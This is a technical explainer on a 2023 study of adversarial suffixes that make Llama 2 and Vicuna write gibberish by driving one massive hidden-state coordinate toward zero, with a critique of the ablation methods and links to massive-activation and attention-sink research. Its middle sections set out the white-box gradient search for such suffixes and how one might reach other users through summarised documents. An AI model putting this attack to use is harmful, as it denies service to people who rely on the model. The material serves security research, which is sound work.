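# Attacks on a single neuron that make a language model produce meaningless text

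## How a language model computes, and what the 2023 attack claimed

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chat assistant repeats this computation, adding one piece to its answer each time. Inside the network, the text becomes long lists of numbers, and changing any single number should make almost no difference to the answer. But in December 2023, Zhao, Li and Sun of Singapore Management University reported in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* that one number inside the models Llama 2 and Vicuna had a very large effect on the output. They also built short strings of odd text that, when added after a question, often made the models answer with nonsense.

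Whether the odd text works through that number depends on where the number sits in the network and which parts of a prompt can affect it, both of which are determined by the network's design. Llama 2 is a family of models from Meta. Its chat versions have from 7 to 70 billion weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every prompt. Vicuna is a chatbot made by training Llama 2 further, so it has the same design.

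### From text to hidden states

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces next-word prediction with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond. "Blue", "green" and "clear" are likely next words, while "refrigerator" is unlikely. A similar but shorter prompt, "The water is", is enough to show the whole computation.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for Llama 2 has about 32,000 entries, according to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*. "The water is" becomes three tokens. (In real use the software also puts a start-of-text marker in front, and a chat model usually gets a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Both matter later.)

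The model then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The length is 5,120 in the 13-billion-weight model and 4,096 in the 7-billion-weight one, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which describes the predecessor whose architecture Llama 2 mostly keeps. The model revises each token's vector as it computes, and the vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each entry in the hidden state is a coordinate. "Neuron 2100" in the 2023 attack study is coordinate 2100 of the 5,120.

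A coordinate has a separate value for every token. For a three-token prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model holds a table of 3 by 5,120 numbers after each layer. Coordinate 2100 is one column of that table, with a value each for "The", "water" and "is". Identifying a single value therefore requires naming the token and the layer as well as the coordinate.

### What a layer does

The 13-billion model has 40 layers and the 7-billion model has 32. Each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. A block reads the hidden states, computes a vector of the same length for each token, and adds it to what was there. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the rule for the Llama family, which in simplified notation is

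new h = h + F(norm(h))

where h is the hidden state, F is the block and norm is a rescaling step. No block overwrites anything. After the last layer of the 13-billion model, a token's hidden state is the vector from the lookup table plus 80 additions, and a large number that an early block puts into one coordinate stays there until some later block adds its opposite. Some newer designs replace this plain sum with a learned weighting over the outputs of earlier blocks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes. Llama 2 does not.

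Before each block, the model normalises each token's hidden state by dividing every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them (the square root of their average squared value). For example, in a toy hidden state with four coordinates, (1, 2, 2, 4), the squares add up to 25 and average 6.25. The root mean square is therefore 2.5, and the block receives (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6). If the 4 were 1,000 instead, the root mean square would be about 500, and the block would receive roughly (0.002, 0.004, 0.004, 2). The last entry would rise only from 1.6 to 2, while the other three would shrink to nearly zero. In a hidden state with 5,120 coordinates, no entry can exceed about 72 (the square root of 5,120) after this step, however large it was before. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which one can fold into the next matrix. Normalisation is thus one way in which a single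 coordinate can affect all the rest. A very large coordinate makes the others smaller, and setting it to zero makes them larger again.

**Attention.** Only the attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's normalised hidden state by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update "is", the block takes the dot product of the query of "is" with each token's key, then divides by the square root of the number of entries in each of these vectors. This gives one score per token. If the scores are 0 for "The", 2 for "water" and 1 for "is", the softmax function converts them to shares of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 by raising the constant e to each score and dividing by the total. The block then averages the three tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares. The 13-billion-parameter model does this in parallel with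 40 separate sets of matrices, called heads, and adds the combined result to the hidden state of "is".

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It uses matrix multiplication to expand the token's normalised hidden state into a longer list of numbers (somewhat under 14,000 in the 13-billion-parameter model), applies a curved function, and then uses matrix multiplication again to shrink the list back to 5,120. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the entries of the longer list neurons, which is a different meaning of the word from the one in the 2023 study.

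After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state of the final token, "is", normalises it once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "clear", appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The rest of the prompt can affect the prediction only through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens into the last token's hidden state.

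### The causal mask

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this type of network, the transformer, sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get a share of exactly zero. This rule, called the causal mask, is needed because the model is trained to predict every token of a text from the ones before it, at all positions at once. Without the mask, it could read each answer from the next position.

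For the example prompt the mask gives the following pattern.

| To update the hidden state of | attention can draw on |
|---|---|
| The | The |
| water | The, water |
| is | The, water, is |

Adding a fourth word, "cold", adds a fourth row to the table and leaves the other three unchanged. For "The", this can be checked layer by layer. Its starting vector comes from the lookup table and depends on nothing else. In the first layer, "The" is the only token its attention can draw on, so its attention share is 1 whatever comes afterwards. Normalisation and the feed-forward block treat each token separately. The hidden state of "The" after the first layer therefore depends on "The" alone, and the same argument applies to every later layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* says that, for the first token, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map that is identical across all prompts.

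So text added at the end of a prompt cannot change any coordinate of the hidden state of the first token, or of any other token before the addition, at any layer. It can still affect the answer, because the added tokens have their own hidden states and receive a share of the attention of every later token, including those of the answer. In a chat model, the first token is normally the start-of-text marker, which is the same for every prompt and has no user text before it, so its hidden states are effectively constant across prompts.

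The mask is a design choice and can be removed. *BOS Summary* (2026) removes it for the start-of-text marker alone, so that this token can draw on the whole prompt while the model reads it. In a model changed this way, a suffix could affect the first token. This can't happen in Llama 2 or Vicuna when they are run normally.

### Perplexity

Researchers who tamper with a model's internals usually gauge the damage with perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The tutorial site Baeldung gives the formula as P(W)^(−1/N), where P(W) is the probability that the model assigns to a text of N tokens.

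Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each predicted from what comes before it. The product is 1/64, and raising it to the power of −1/3 gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000.

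Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured a perplexity of 4.88 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After they set two of the model's internal values to zero, the perplexity rose to 5,729. A model that gives so little probability to ordinary English is unlikely to produce much of it, although perplexity does not directly measure whether a model's own writing makes sense.

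### The claim and its premises

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues reported that three models (Llama 2 in two sizes, and Vicuna) each had one coordinate in an early layer that affected the output far more than its neighbours did. When they scaled it to under half its normal value, the model's answer became gibberish. They then used an optimisation program to search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens placed after the question, that would drive the same coordinate towards zero without changing the network. With such a suffix added to a question about how planes fly, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 returned a run of brackets and single letters. The suffixes also worked on many questions not used in the search. The researchers wrote that the reasons the coordinate existed and the suffixes carried over "remain a mystery to us".

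Taken apart, the claim has four premises:

1. One internal value has an outsized effect on the model's output.
2. A suffix can push that value towards zero.
3. When the value is near zero, the model writes nonsense.
4. A suffix found with one prompt also works on new prompts.

The evidence for the four premises comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, someone with access to the network's internals sets a coordinate to zero and looks at the answer, which directly tests whether the coordinate has an outsized effect and whether zeroing it produces nonsense. The second kind changes only the text, by adding a suffix. If nonsense follows, the suffix may have acted through the coordinate, but odd text can also disrupt a model in other ways, and the output alone doesn't show which happened. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so if the value that matters sits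 on the first token, no suffix can lower it, and a suffix that works must work in some other way. All four premises could even be true of some value in the network while the explanation that joins them is wrong.

The 2023 paper states its claim more strongly in the introduction than in the abstract. The introduction describes a way to "completely disable an LLM", while the abstract says the suffixes "frequently" produce meaningless responses. The abstract is closer to the results, in which the attack succeeded on 18 to 36 percent of the prompts it was optimised on, depending on the model.

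### Who could carry it out, and what harm it would do

To find the coordinate, an attacker sets internal values to zero one at a time and runs the model again after each change, which users of a commercial chat service cannot do. Building the suffix requires even more access. At every step, the search program reads the hidden state after a chosen layer. It then works backwards through the weights, from the target value to the input, to compute a gradient, which estimates how much the target value would change if a given token of the suffix were replaced. Without the gradient, the program would have to try replacement tokens more or less blindly, and without the hidden state, it could not tell whether a replacement had helped.

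Llama 2 meets both needs because Meta released its weights to the public for research and commercial use. Touvron and colleagues contrast this with closed "product" models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Once a suffix has been found, using it requires no access to the weights, because it is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Transfer to new prompts therefore matters for security, since a suffix found by one search on a copy of the model could be used against many users of the same model. The 2023 claim does not include transfer to a different model whose weights the attacker has never had.

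The harm from this attack is loss of service. The model gives neither a useful answer nor a dangerous one. Many of the test prompts asked for harmful instructions, and the attack counted as a success when the reply was meaningless. Someone who types such a suffix into their own chat spoils only their own answer. The suffix would become an attack on other people if it got into a prompt they depend on, for instance inside a document that an assistant has to summarise. Zhao and colleagues tested the simpler case, with the suffix attached directly to the question.

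## What the study calls a neuron, and how it measured the effect

Zhao and colleagues found the coordinate with their own toolkit, Casper, which disables one part of a language model at a time, either a whole layer or a single "neuron", and records how much the output changes. Researchers use the word "neuron" for at least two different things, and a reader who assumes the wrong one will misjudge how strange the result is.

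### One column of the hidden states

Each layer produces a latent vector, or hidden state, and the study calls entry i of that vector neuron i. Neuron 2100 is therefore coordinate 2100 of the hidden state. To disable a neuron, the researchers "set all of its value to 0", and their formula uses a bold zero, the usual symbol for a list of zeros. A coordinate has one value for each token, so the natural reading is that the Casper toolkit sets the coordinate to zero for every token, which takes three zeros for the prompt "The water is". Casper's website, *Causality Analysis for LLMs*, gives the same definition.

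Unlike a coordinate of the hidden state, a feed-forward neuron is one entry in the longer list inside a feed-forward block. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) disables such neurons by setting their entries to zero. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) lists both widths for several models. In the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the hidden state has 768 coordinates and each feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons. The number 2100 can therefore refer to a neuron in any of that model's feed-forward blocks, but not to a coordinate of its hidden state.

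The study uses the word "neuron" in a normal way. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of this kind of experiment, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call any single entry of an activation vector a neuron, whether the vector is the output of a whole layer or of a block inside it. They acknowledge that neurons in different places often encode different types of features, which the shared name hides.

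One would expect zeroing a coordinate to do more damage than zeroing a feed-forward neuron. Zeroing a neuron removes one of the nearly 14,000 contributions that a single block of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 makes to the hidden state. A coordinate is a running total. After the third layer, coordinate 2100 holds its starting value from the lookup table plus whatever six blocks have added. Zeroing it erases that whole total, and every later block receives the altered value.

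Normalisation spreads the damage further, to entries the experimenter did not change. In the toy hidden state (1, 2, 2, 1,000), setting the last entry to zero lowers the root mean square from about 500 to 1.5, and the next block receives (0.67, 1.33, 1.33, 0). The first three entries reach the block more than 300 times larger than before.

Zhao and colleagues were surprised because they expected one neuron among thousands to have a negligible effect. The result is only partly explained by the fact that this neuron is a total that all later blocks share. The other 5,119 coordinates are shared totals too, and zeroing nearly any of them changed almost nothing.

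The experiment also cannot show which of the coordinate's values the model needed, because clearing a whole column removes the values at the first token, every word of the question and every token of the system prompt together. This matters for the attack because a suffix can change the values only at its own tokens and later ones.

### Normal run, altered run, comparison

Casper is based on causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with a medical example. A drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and some internal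 component to the aspirin.

Casper's version has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the output.
2. Run it on the same prompt again, but set one coordinate to zero after a chosen layer and let the later layers compute from the altered hidden states.
3. Take the difference between the two outputs.

The general name for step 2 is ablation. Averaging the difference over m prompts gives the average indirect effect, or AIE:

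AIE = (1/m) Σ |N(x_i) − M(x_i)|

Here x_i is the i-th prompt, N(x_i) is the normal model's output for it, and M(x_i) is the ablated model's output.

Zhao and colleagues call these outputs logits, but a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The study's figures are single numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers describe a drop from 0.998 to 0.374, in one sentence, as a fall in both the logit and the probability. The figures therefore appear to be probabilities, most likely of the answer's first token.

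With probabilities, the formula is easy to work through. The numbers below are invented, for two prompts and two coordinates.

| Prompt and first token of the normal answer | Normal run | Coordinate 2100 at zero | Coordinate 311 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I pick a lock?" → "I" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.979 |
| "Which planet is the largest?" → "The" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.702 |

For coordinate 2100 the differences are 0.96 and 0.69, so the AIE is 0.825. For coordinate 311 they are 0.001 and 0.002, so the AIE is 0.0015. The formula uses absolute values, so a rise counts the same as a fall. Otherwise, the two changes for coordinate 311 would partly cancel.

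The model's initial probability for its first token limits how large the effect can be. On the planet question that probability is 0.70, so ablation can lower it by at most 0.70, even if the answer becomes meaningless. An AIE close to 1 requires a prompt on which the model was almost certain of its first token. Refusals meet this condition. For harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues report a figure of 0.99 for "I cannot".

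It is less clear which token's probability the figures give. The study attributes the fall from 0.998 to 0.374 to the word "Sorry", yet the answer listed with 0.998 begins "I cannot". If Casper records the probability of whichever token is most likely, two quite different answers could get nearly the same figure, and the AIE would miss the change. This is probably not a problem for the main result. If it does record that probability, an AIE near 1 would require even the most likely token to have a probability near 0, which happens only when the model spreads probability over a great many tokens. Tracking one fixed token whose probability collapses would produce such a value much more easily.

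Casper's "indirect effect" is also looser than the one in the 2020 work, and Zhao and colleagues call it only "similar". Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, starting from prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change ran through one neuron (again a coordinate of the hidden state), they kept the "nurse" prompt but gave the neuron, only at the position of "nurse", the value it would have had with "man". The model really produces that value, and the two prompts differ in one respect, so a large effect means the neuron carries information about gender.

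Casper uses no second prompt. It sets the coordinate to zero at every position, which measures how much the model depends on that coordinate for any purpose. Mueller and colleagues define indirect effect broadly enough to include this, since they allow any replacement value. They say such input-independent ablations have high recall and low precision, meaning that they catch most components a task needs but also many that have little to do with it. In their example, disabling a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make the verb "is" less likely than "are", although the neuron has no general role in grammar.

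### What the scan found

Zhao and colleagues applied Casper to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to the 13-billion version of Vicuna, all with the same Llama 2 system prompt. They used benign questions, harmful requests, and adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests with optimised text added to make the model comply. A complete scan of the 13-billion model takes about 200,000 altered runs for every prompt, because the model has 5,120 coordinates after each of its 40 layers.

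For each layer, the researchers first measured the gap between the highest and lowest AIE of any coordinate. For harmful prompts, the gap was wide in the first three layers they examined and close to zero in the deeper ones. For benign prompts, it was also widest in the early layers, but a few coordinates in late layers, such as 37 and 38, had sizeable effects too. For adversarial prompts, the gaps were spread evenly across all layers.

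In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, most coordinates had an AIE near 0, but coordinate 2100 had an AIE close to 1 in layers 1 and 2. The study's numbering leaves out the model's first layer, so these are the second and third layers. Coordinate 2100 also stood out in layer 2 of Vicuna, as did coordinate 2533 in layer 1 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The matching number in Vicuna, which Zhao and colleagues found intriguing, is what one would expect of a model made from Llama 2, since further training adjusts weights without reordering the coordinates. It would take a large change to move an important coordinate's role elsewhere. Vicuna therefore shows that the effect survives additional training, but it isn't an independent case. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is better evidence because it has its own weights and a hidden state of a different length. Its coordinate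 has a different number, as expected, because coordinate numbers don't correspond between separately trained models.

Testing the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna would have shown whether coordinate 2533 also keeps its effect after further training. The researchers left that model out because its safety training barely worked. With its official system prompt, it gave harmful answers to 40 to 50 percent of harmful requests. This was a sensible reason in a study mostly about safety training, but it is irrelevant to whether one coordinate can break the model.

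Although the "A" in AIE stands for "average", each plot that shows coordinates 2100 and 2533 standing out covers a single prompt, so the sum in the formula has only one term. Zhao and colleagues call these results representative. *LLMScan* (2024), a later framework that uses causal analysis to detect misbehaviour, skips individual neurons because they "generally have minimal impact on the model's response", and cites the 2023 study for this.

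Coordinate 2100 had a lower AIE on an adversarial prompt than on a benign or harmful one, although the AIE was still relatively high. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this difference could be used to detect adversarial prompts. But the AIE could also be lower because the model was less certain of its normal answer to begin with. If the model gives the first token of that answer a probability of 0.5, zeroing the coordinate can lower the probability by at most 0.5, even when the answer turns to nonsense. Dividing each drop in probability by the starting probability would distinguish lower initial certainty from a weaker effect of the coordinate.

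### Turning the value up and down

Zeroing a coordinate compares only its normal value with zero. To test other values, Zhao and colleagues multiplied coordinate 2100 by factors from 0 to 6 while the model answered a harmful prompt, and compared each answer with the normal one.

| Value, as a share of normal | Answer | Similarity to the normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| above about 70%, up to 600% | identical to the normal answer | 1 |
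| about 50% to 70% | a generic refusal, such as "I am sorry..." | about 0.2 |
| below about 50% | gibberish | close to 0 |

The last column is cosine similarity, which compares two texts by turning each into a vector. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors with nothing in common score 0. The scores depend on how the answers are turned into vectors, and Zhao and colleagues do not name the method they used. The simplest method is to count words. For example, "I cannot fulfil your request" has five different words and "I am sorry" has three, and they share only "I". The dot product is 1, the lengths are √5 and √3, and the similarity is 1/√15, or about 0.26.

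That is close to the reported 0.2, which may be a hint that the number in the middle row measures shared wording. The normal answer to a harmful request is also a refusal, and a method that captures meaning would probably score two refusals as much more alike. If the number does measure wording, as it seems to, the model's behaviour barely changed between 50 and 70 percent, because it kept refusing in blander words. A score near 0 doesn't identify gibberish either, since a well-written text on an unrelated subject, such as a recipe, would also score near 0. The evidence for nonsense is the text of the answers.

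The researchers add that the pattern held across many prompts, but they don't say how many. Their introduction mentions that changing the coordinate might also get past the safety training, but the model didn't comply with the harmful request in any of the three ranges in the scaling test.

The test adds to the zeroing result by showing that the model fails once this coordinate falls to around half its normal value, and that raising the coordinate does not make the model fail.

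### From "zeroing it breaks the model" to "it controls the model's intelligence"

The scaling test supports the claim that the model cannot write sensibly when coordinate 2100 is low. Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that the coordinate seems to control the model's "intelligence". But the model could need the coordinate to stay above some level without the coordinate producing its intelligence. If the coordinate set the level of intelligence, one would expect somewhat worse answers at 80 percent and perhaps better ones at 200 percent, but the answer stayed word for word the same from about 70 to 600 percent.

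Some of the damage may also come from the choice of zero as the replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no value that means "nothing here", so every ablation has to put some number in the component's place. Zero is an arbitrary choice for the model, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and Mueller and colleagues warn that it may lie outside the range of values a component ever takes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had already noted that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably hurt a network badly, whatever the unit does.

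Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the harm from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model into a state that did not occur in training. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Removing only that component's information should leave the classifier at 50:50, whereas giving the component the value for the other input makes the classifier choose the wrong answer with certainty.

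To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson use optimisation to find the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a component. They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component among 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the best constant did only 11.1 percent as much harm as zero did, so most of the harm measured by zero ablation there was spoofing.

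Setting a unit to zero does not always do more damage than setting it to its average, though. In the 2018 work, on networks that classify small images, zeroing units did significantly less damage. In *Through the Looking Glass*, replacing the important components with zero, their average or a value from another input broke predictions at rates within seven percentage points of each other. How far a component's average lies from zero is a good predictor of whether the methods disagree. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammar scores from zeroing units with those from setting them to their average in seven models. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models where the averages were almost zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where they often were not.

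Coordinate 2100 is an extreme case of an average far from zero. Sun and colleagues, in their study of massive activations, found two huge values in the 13-billion Llama 2, at coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token. Over 100 texts they averaged −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of 14.6 and 8.0. Zero is more than 85 standard deviations away from either. (These figures apply from the fourth layer on, slightly later than the layers where Zhao and colleagues saw coordinate 2100 stand out, so they are a guide to the size of the problem more than an exact measure of it.)

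The scaling test weakens this objection. Setting the coordinate to six times its normal value left the answer unchanged, even though that value is presumably just as unfamiliar to the model as zero, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the collapse. The model seems to work only when the coordinate is large, but exactly how large seems to matter fairly little.

A model may need a component even if the component's output carries no information about the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads, treats a component's output as an average plus a variation that depends on the input. Setting the output to its average removes only the variation, while setting it to zero removes both. A large effect from zeroing is therefore evidence that the model needs the component in some form, and *Thinking Sparks!* claims only this for its own results. For the two values that Sun and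 colleagues measured, the variation is about 1 percent of the average, so zeroing them mostly removes a constant.

Li and Janson ran into the same issue and changed their procedure. When they zero a component in GPT-2, they leave its value at the first token unchanged, because that value is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the input. They regard it as a structural part of the network. Casper doesn't make this exception, so a constant that the model depends on at the first token will get a high AIE.

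A swap could test whether the coordinate carries information about the prompt or the model only needs it to function. Experimenters would take the coordinate's value from one prompt, insert it while the model answers another, and see whether the answer changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares swaps of this kind with deletion, for groups of components in the smallest GPT-2. When the model had to recall facts, the first feed-forward block ranked first whether the experimenters swapped it, zeroed it or set it to its average, so a component can be both indispensable and informative. Zhao and colleagues report no swap for coordinate 2100. The closest experiment is by Sun and colleagues, who set both huge values to their averages and saw no loss of performance.

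## Why one coordinate matters so much

Coordinate 2100 had already turned up in other work. In October 2023, two months before the attack study, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, reported that two of the 5,120 coordinates in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 mattered far more than any others. They were numbers 2100 and 4743. This group, at Fudan University, was not working on attacks, and it reached the coordinates through the model's weights. (Jun Zhao was its first author. The Zhao of the attack study is Wei Zhao.)

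### The search for a language region

The Fudan researchers wanted to find the part of the model that handles language in general. They trained Llama 2 further on six languages, one at a time, and recorded how much each weight changed. They reasoned that all six languages share the same basic rules, so the weights that hold those rules should barely change. When they disturbed the 1 percent of weights that had changed least, the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Chinese text rose to about 62,000. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen weights left it at about 6.

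Many of the sensitive weights lay in the same few rows and columns of the model's matrices, which suggested that particular coordinates were responsible. Zhao and colleagues at Fudan therefore disturbed one coordinate at a time, in every layer. Disturbing coordinate 2100 or 4743 did much more damage than disturbing any of the next three on the list. Disturbing coordinate 2800, which they picked at random for comparison, did none.

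They then changed a single weight, the learned scale that normalisation applies to coordinate 2100 before the second layer's attention block. Resetting it to 1, its value before training, raised the perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. Multiplying the scale by ten instead raised the perplexity to 4,363, and multiplying by four raised it to 258. After the fourfold change, the model continued "Fudan University is located in" with "Tertian, ancis located tet tet at tete". The same kind of change to coordinates 2800 and 4200 did no harm, and neither did resetting the scale for 2100 one layer earlier.

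Training had probably pushed this scale below 0.1, because the damage grew with the multiplier and a value of 1 did more damage than ten times the learned value. If so, the Fudan test broke the model by amplifying coordinate 2100 too much, whereas Casper broke it by removing the coordinate. In Casper's scaling test, six times the normal value changed nothing, but that test multiplied the value before normalisation, which limits how large any coordinate can get. The learned scale acts after normalisation, so nothing limits it.

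*Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, repeated these figures and tested whether the two coordinates account for all the damage. The researchers ranked weights by an estimate of how much the model's error would grow without them. Zeroing the top-ranked row or column of each matrix raised the perplexity to 5,218, but only to 11 if they spared coordinates 2100 and 4743. Zeroing the top ten raised it to about 514,000 even with those two spared. So the two coordinates account for nearly all the damage from zeroing one row or column per matrix, but the model depends on others too.

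Both Fudan papers treat the sensitive weights as a region for linguistic competence. Their tests show that language fails without these weights, but it would also fail without any other part that the rest of the network needs in order to run, whether or not that part has anything to do with language.

### Two very large numbers

Sun and colleagues, who measured the coordinate averages given earlier, ran short sentences through Llama 2 and examined the size of every value in the hidden states. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two largest values had magnitudes of 1,264 and 781, while the third largest was 51 and the median was 0.4. The two largest were always on the first token, at coordinates 2100 and 4743, the same pair that the Fudan group had found.

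Massive activations are values that exceed 100 in magnitude and are at least around 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter model has up to four, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

The attack study singled out coordinate 2100 in the larger model and 2533 in the smaller one, and both are on these lists. If the Casper results were unrelated to massive activations, the chance of both coordinates matching would be about 1 in 5 million (2 in 5,120 times 2 in 4,096).

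A massive activation is a single value at one coordinate of one token, but Casper zeroed the coordinate at every token. Sun and colleagues checked whether coordinates with massive activations are also outlier features, which earlier research had described as coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model has 10 outlier features and the 13-billion-parameter model has 25, and none of them coincides with a massive activation. Coordinate 2100 is therefore not especially large after the first token, so the damage from zeroing it at every token probably came mostly from the first one.

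Two differences in set-up could have weakened the comparison. Sun and colleagues mostly used base models and left out the start-of-text marker, whereas the attack study used chat models and included the marker. The attack study therefore repeated the measurement with the marker, and separately with the chat versions. In both sizes of Llama 2, the large values stayed at the same coordinates, and in the chat versions their magnitudes were also similar.

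### Zero against the average

The large values first appear in the fourth layer of the 13-billion-parameter model and the second layer of the 7-billion-parameter one. To find out what these values do, the researchers changed them only in that layer and let the remaining layers compute as usual. In one test they set the values to zero, and in another they set each value to its average over 100 texts.

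| Model and measure | Unaltered | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| 13 billion, accuracy on five question sets | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |
| 7 billion, perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| 7 billion, accuracy on five question sets | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |

Three of the question sets offer two choices and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40 percent. When the massive activations were set to zero, both models scored slightly below that. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized values made no difference.

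The model therefore depends on these values being large, but not on their small variations from text to text. Sun and colleagues compare them to a bias, the constant b in a formula such as y = Wx + b. This is another reason to doubt that coordinate 2100 controls the model's "intelligence".

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers zeroed coordinates 2100 and 4743 together, so the figure of 5,729 measures the damage from losing both. They report no test with 2100 alone.

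Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, ran the same comparison on a much wider range of models, this time with the start-of-text marker. The Llama 2 result held up, but it did not generalise to every model with massive activations. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Unaltered | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
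| Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Phi-4 and OPT have massive activations but hardly depend on them, and one version of OLMo 2 had none. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to distinguish the models that collapse from those that don't. Models showed a weak tendency to collapse if their large values shot up within the first few layers, stayed level and dropped sharply at the end. Llama 2 fits this pattern, but one of the Gemma models collapsed without following it. Finding a huge value inside a model is therefore not enough to conclude that an attacker could break the model there.

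### From a large value to a constant

Two numbers on one token can affect everything the model writes, and the effect starts with normalisation. After the fourth layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the first token's hidden state has two entries of magnitude 1,264 and 781. The other 5,118 are so much smaller that they can be ignored here. The squares of the two large entries add up to about 2.2 million. Dividing by 5,120, the total number of entries, gives 431, and the square root of that is about 21.

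Dividing by 21 reduces the two large values to about 61 and 38, and a value of 0.4 to about 0.02. The next block then multiplies by the learned scales, but the vector it works with is close to zero at nearly every coordinate except 2100 and 4743.

Because those two values hardly vary, the block gets almost the same input whatever the first token is. Sun and colleagues show this for the 7-billion-parameter model, using a text in which the word "Who" and a line break both carried massive activations. After normalisation, the two tokens had nearly identical vectors.

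The attention block then multiplies the vector by its key and value matrices. Because the vector has only two large entries, the key is roughly 61 times one row of the key matrix plus 38 times another, ignoring signs and learned scales. The value is the same combination of rows from the value matrix. The weights fix both, so each attention head's key and value for the first token are practically constant.

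This constant key attracts a lot of attention. In the layers after the massive activations appear, the scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, and the scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax turns that modest gap into a very uneven split. Suppose the first token scores 0.5 and nine other tokens score −4 each. Raising e to these scores gives 1.65 for the first token and 0.018 for each of the others, so the first token gets about 91 percent of the attention and the others get about 1 percent each. Researchers call a token that receives this much attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink.

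If 91 percent of the attention falls on a value vector that never changes, the block adds nearly the same vector to every later token, in every prompt. Sun and colleagues measured this in the 7-billion-parameter model with the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The part of the attention output that came from "Summer" and the first full stop was almost identical at every token. Within any one layer, it was also much the same across four other prompts.

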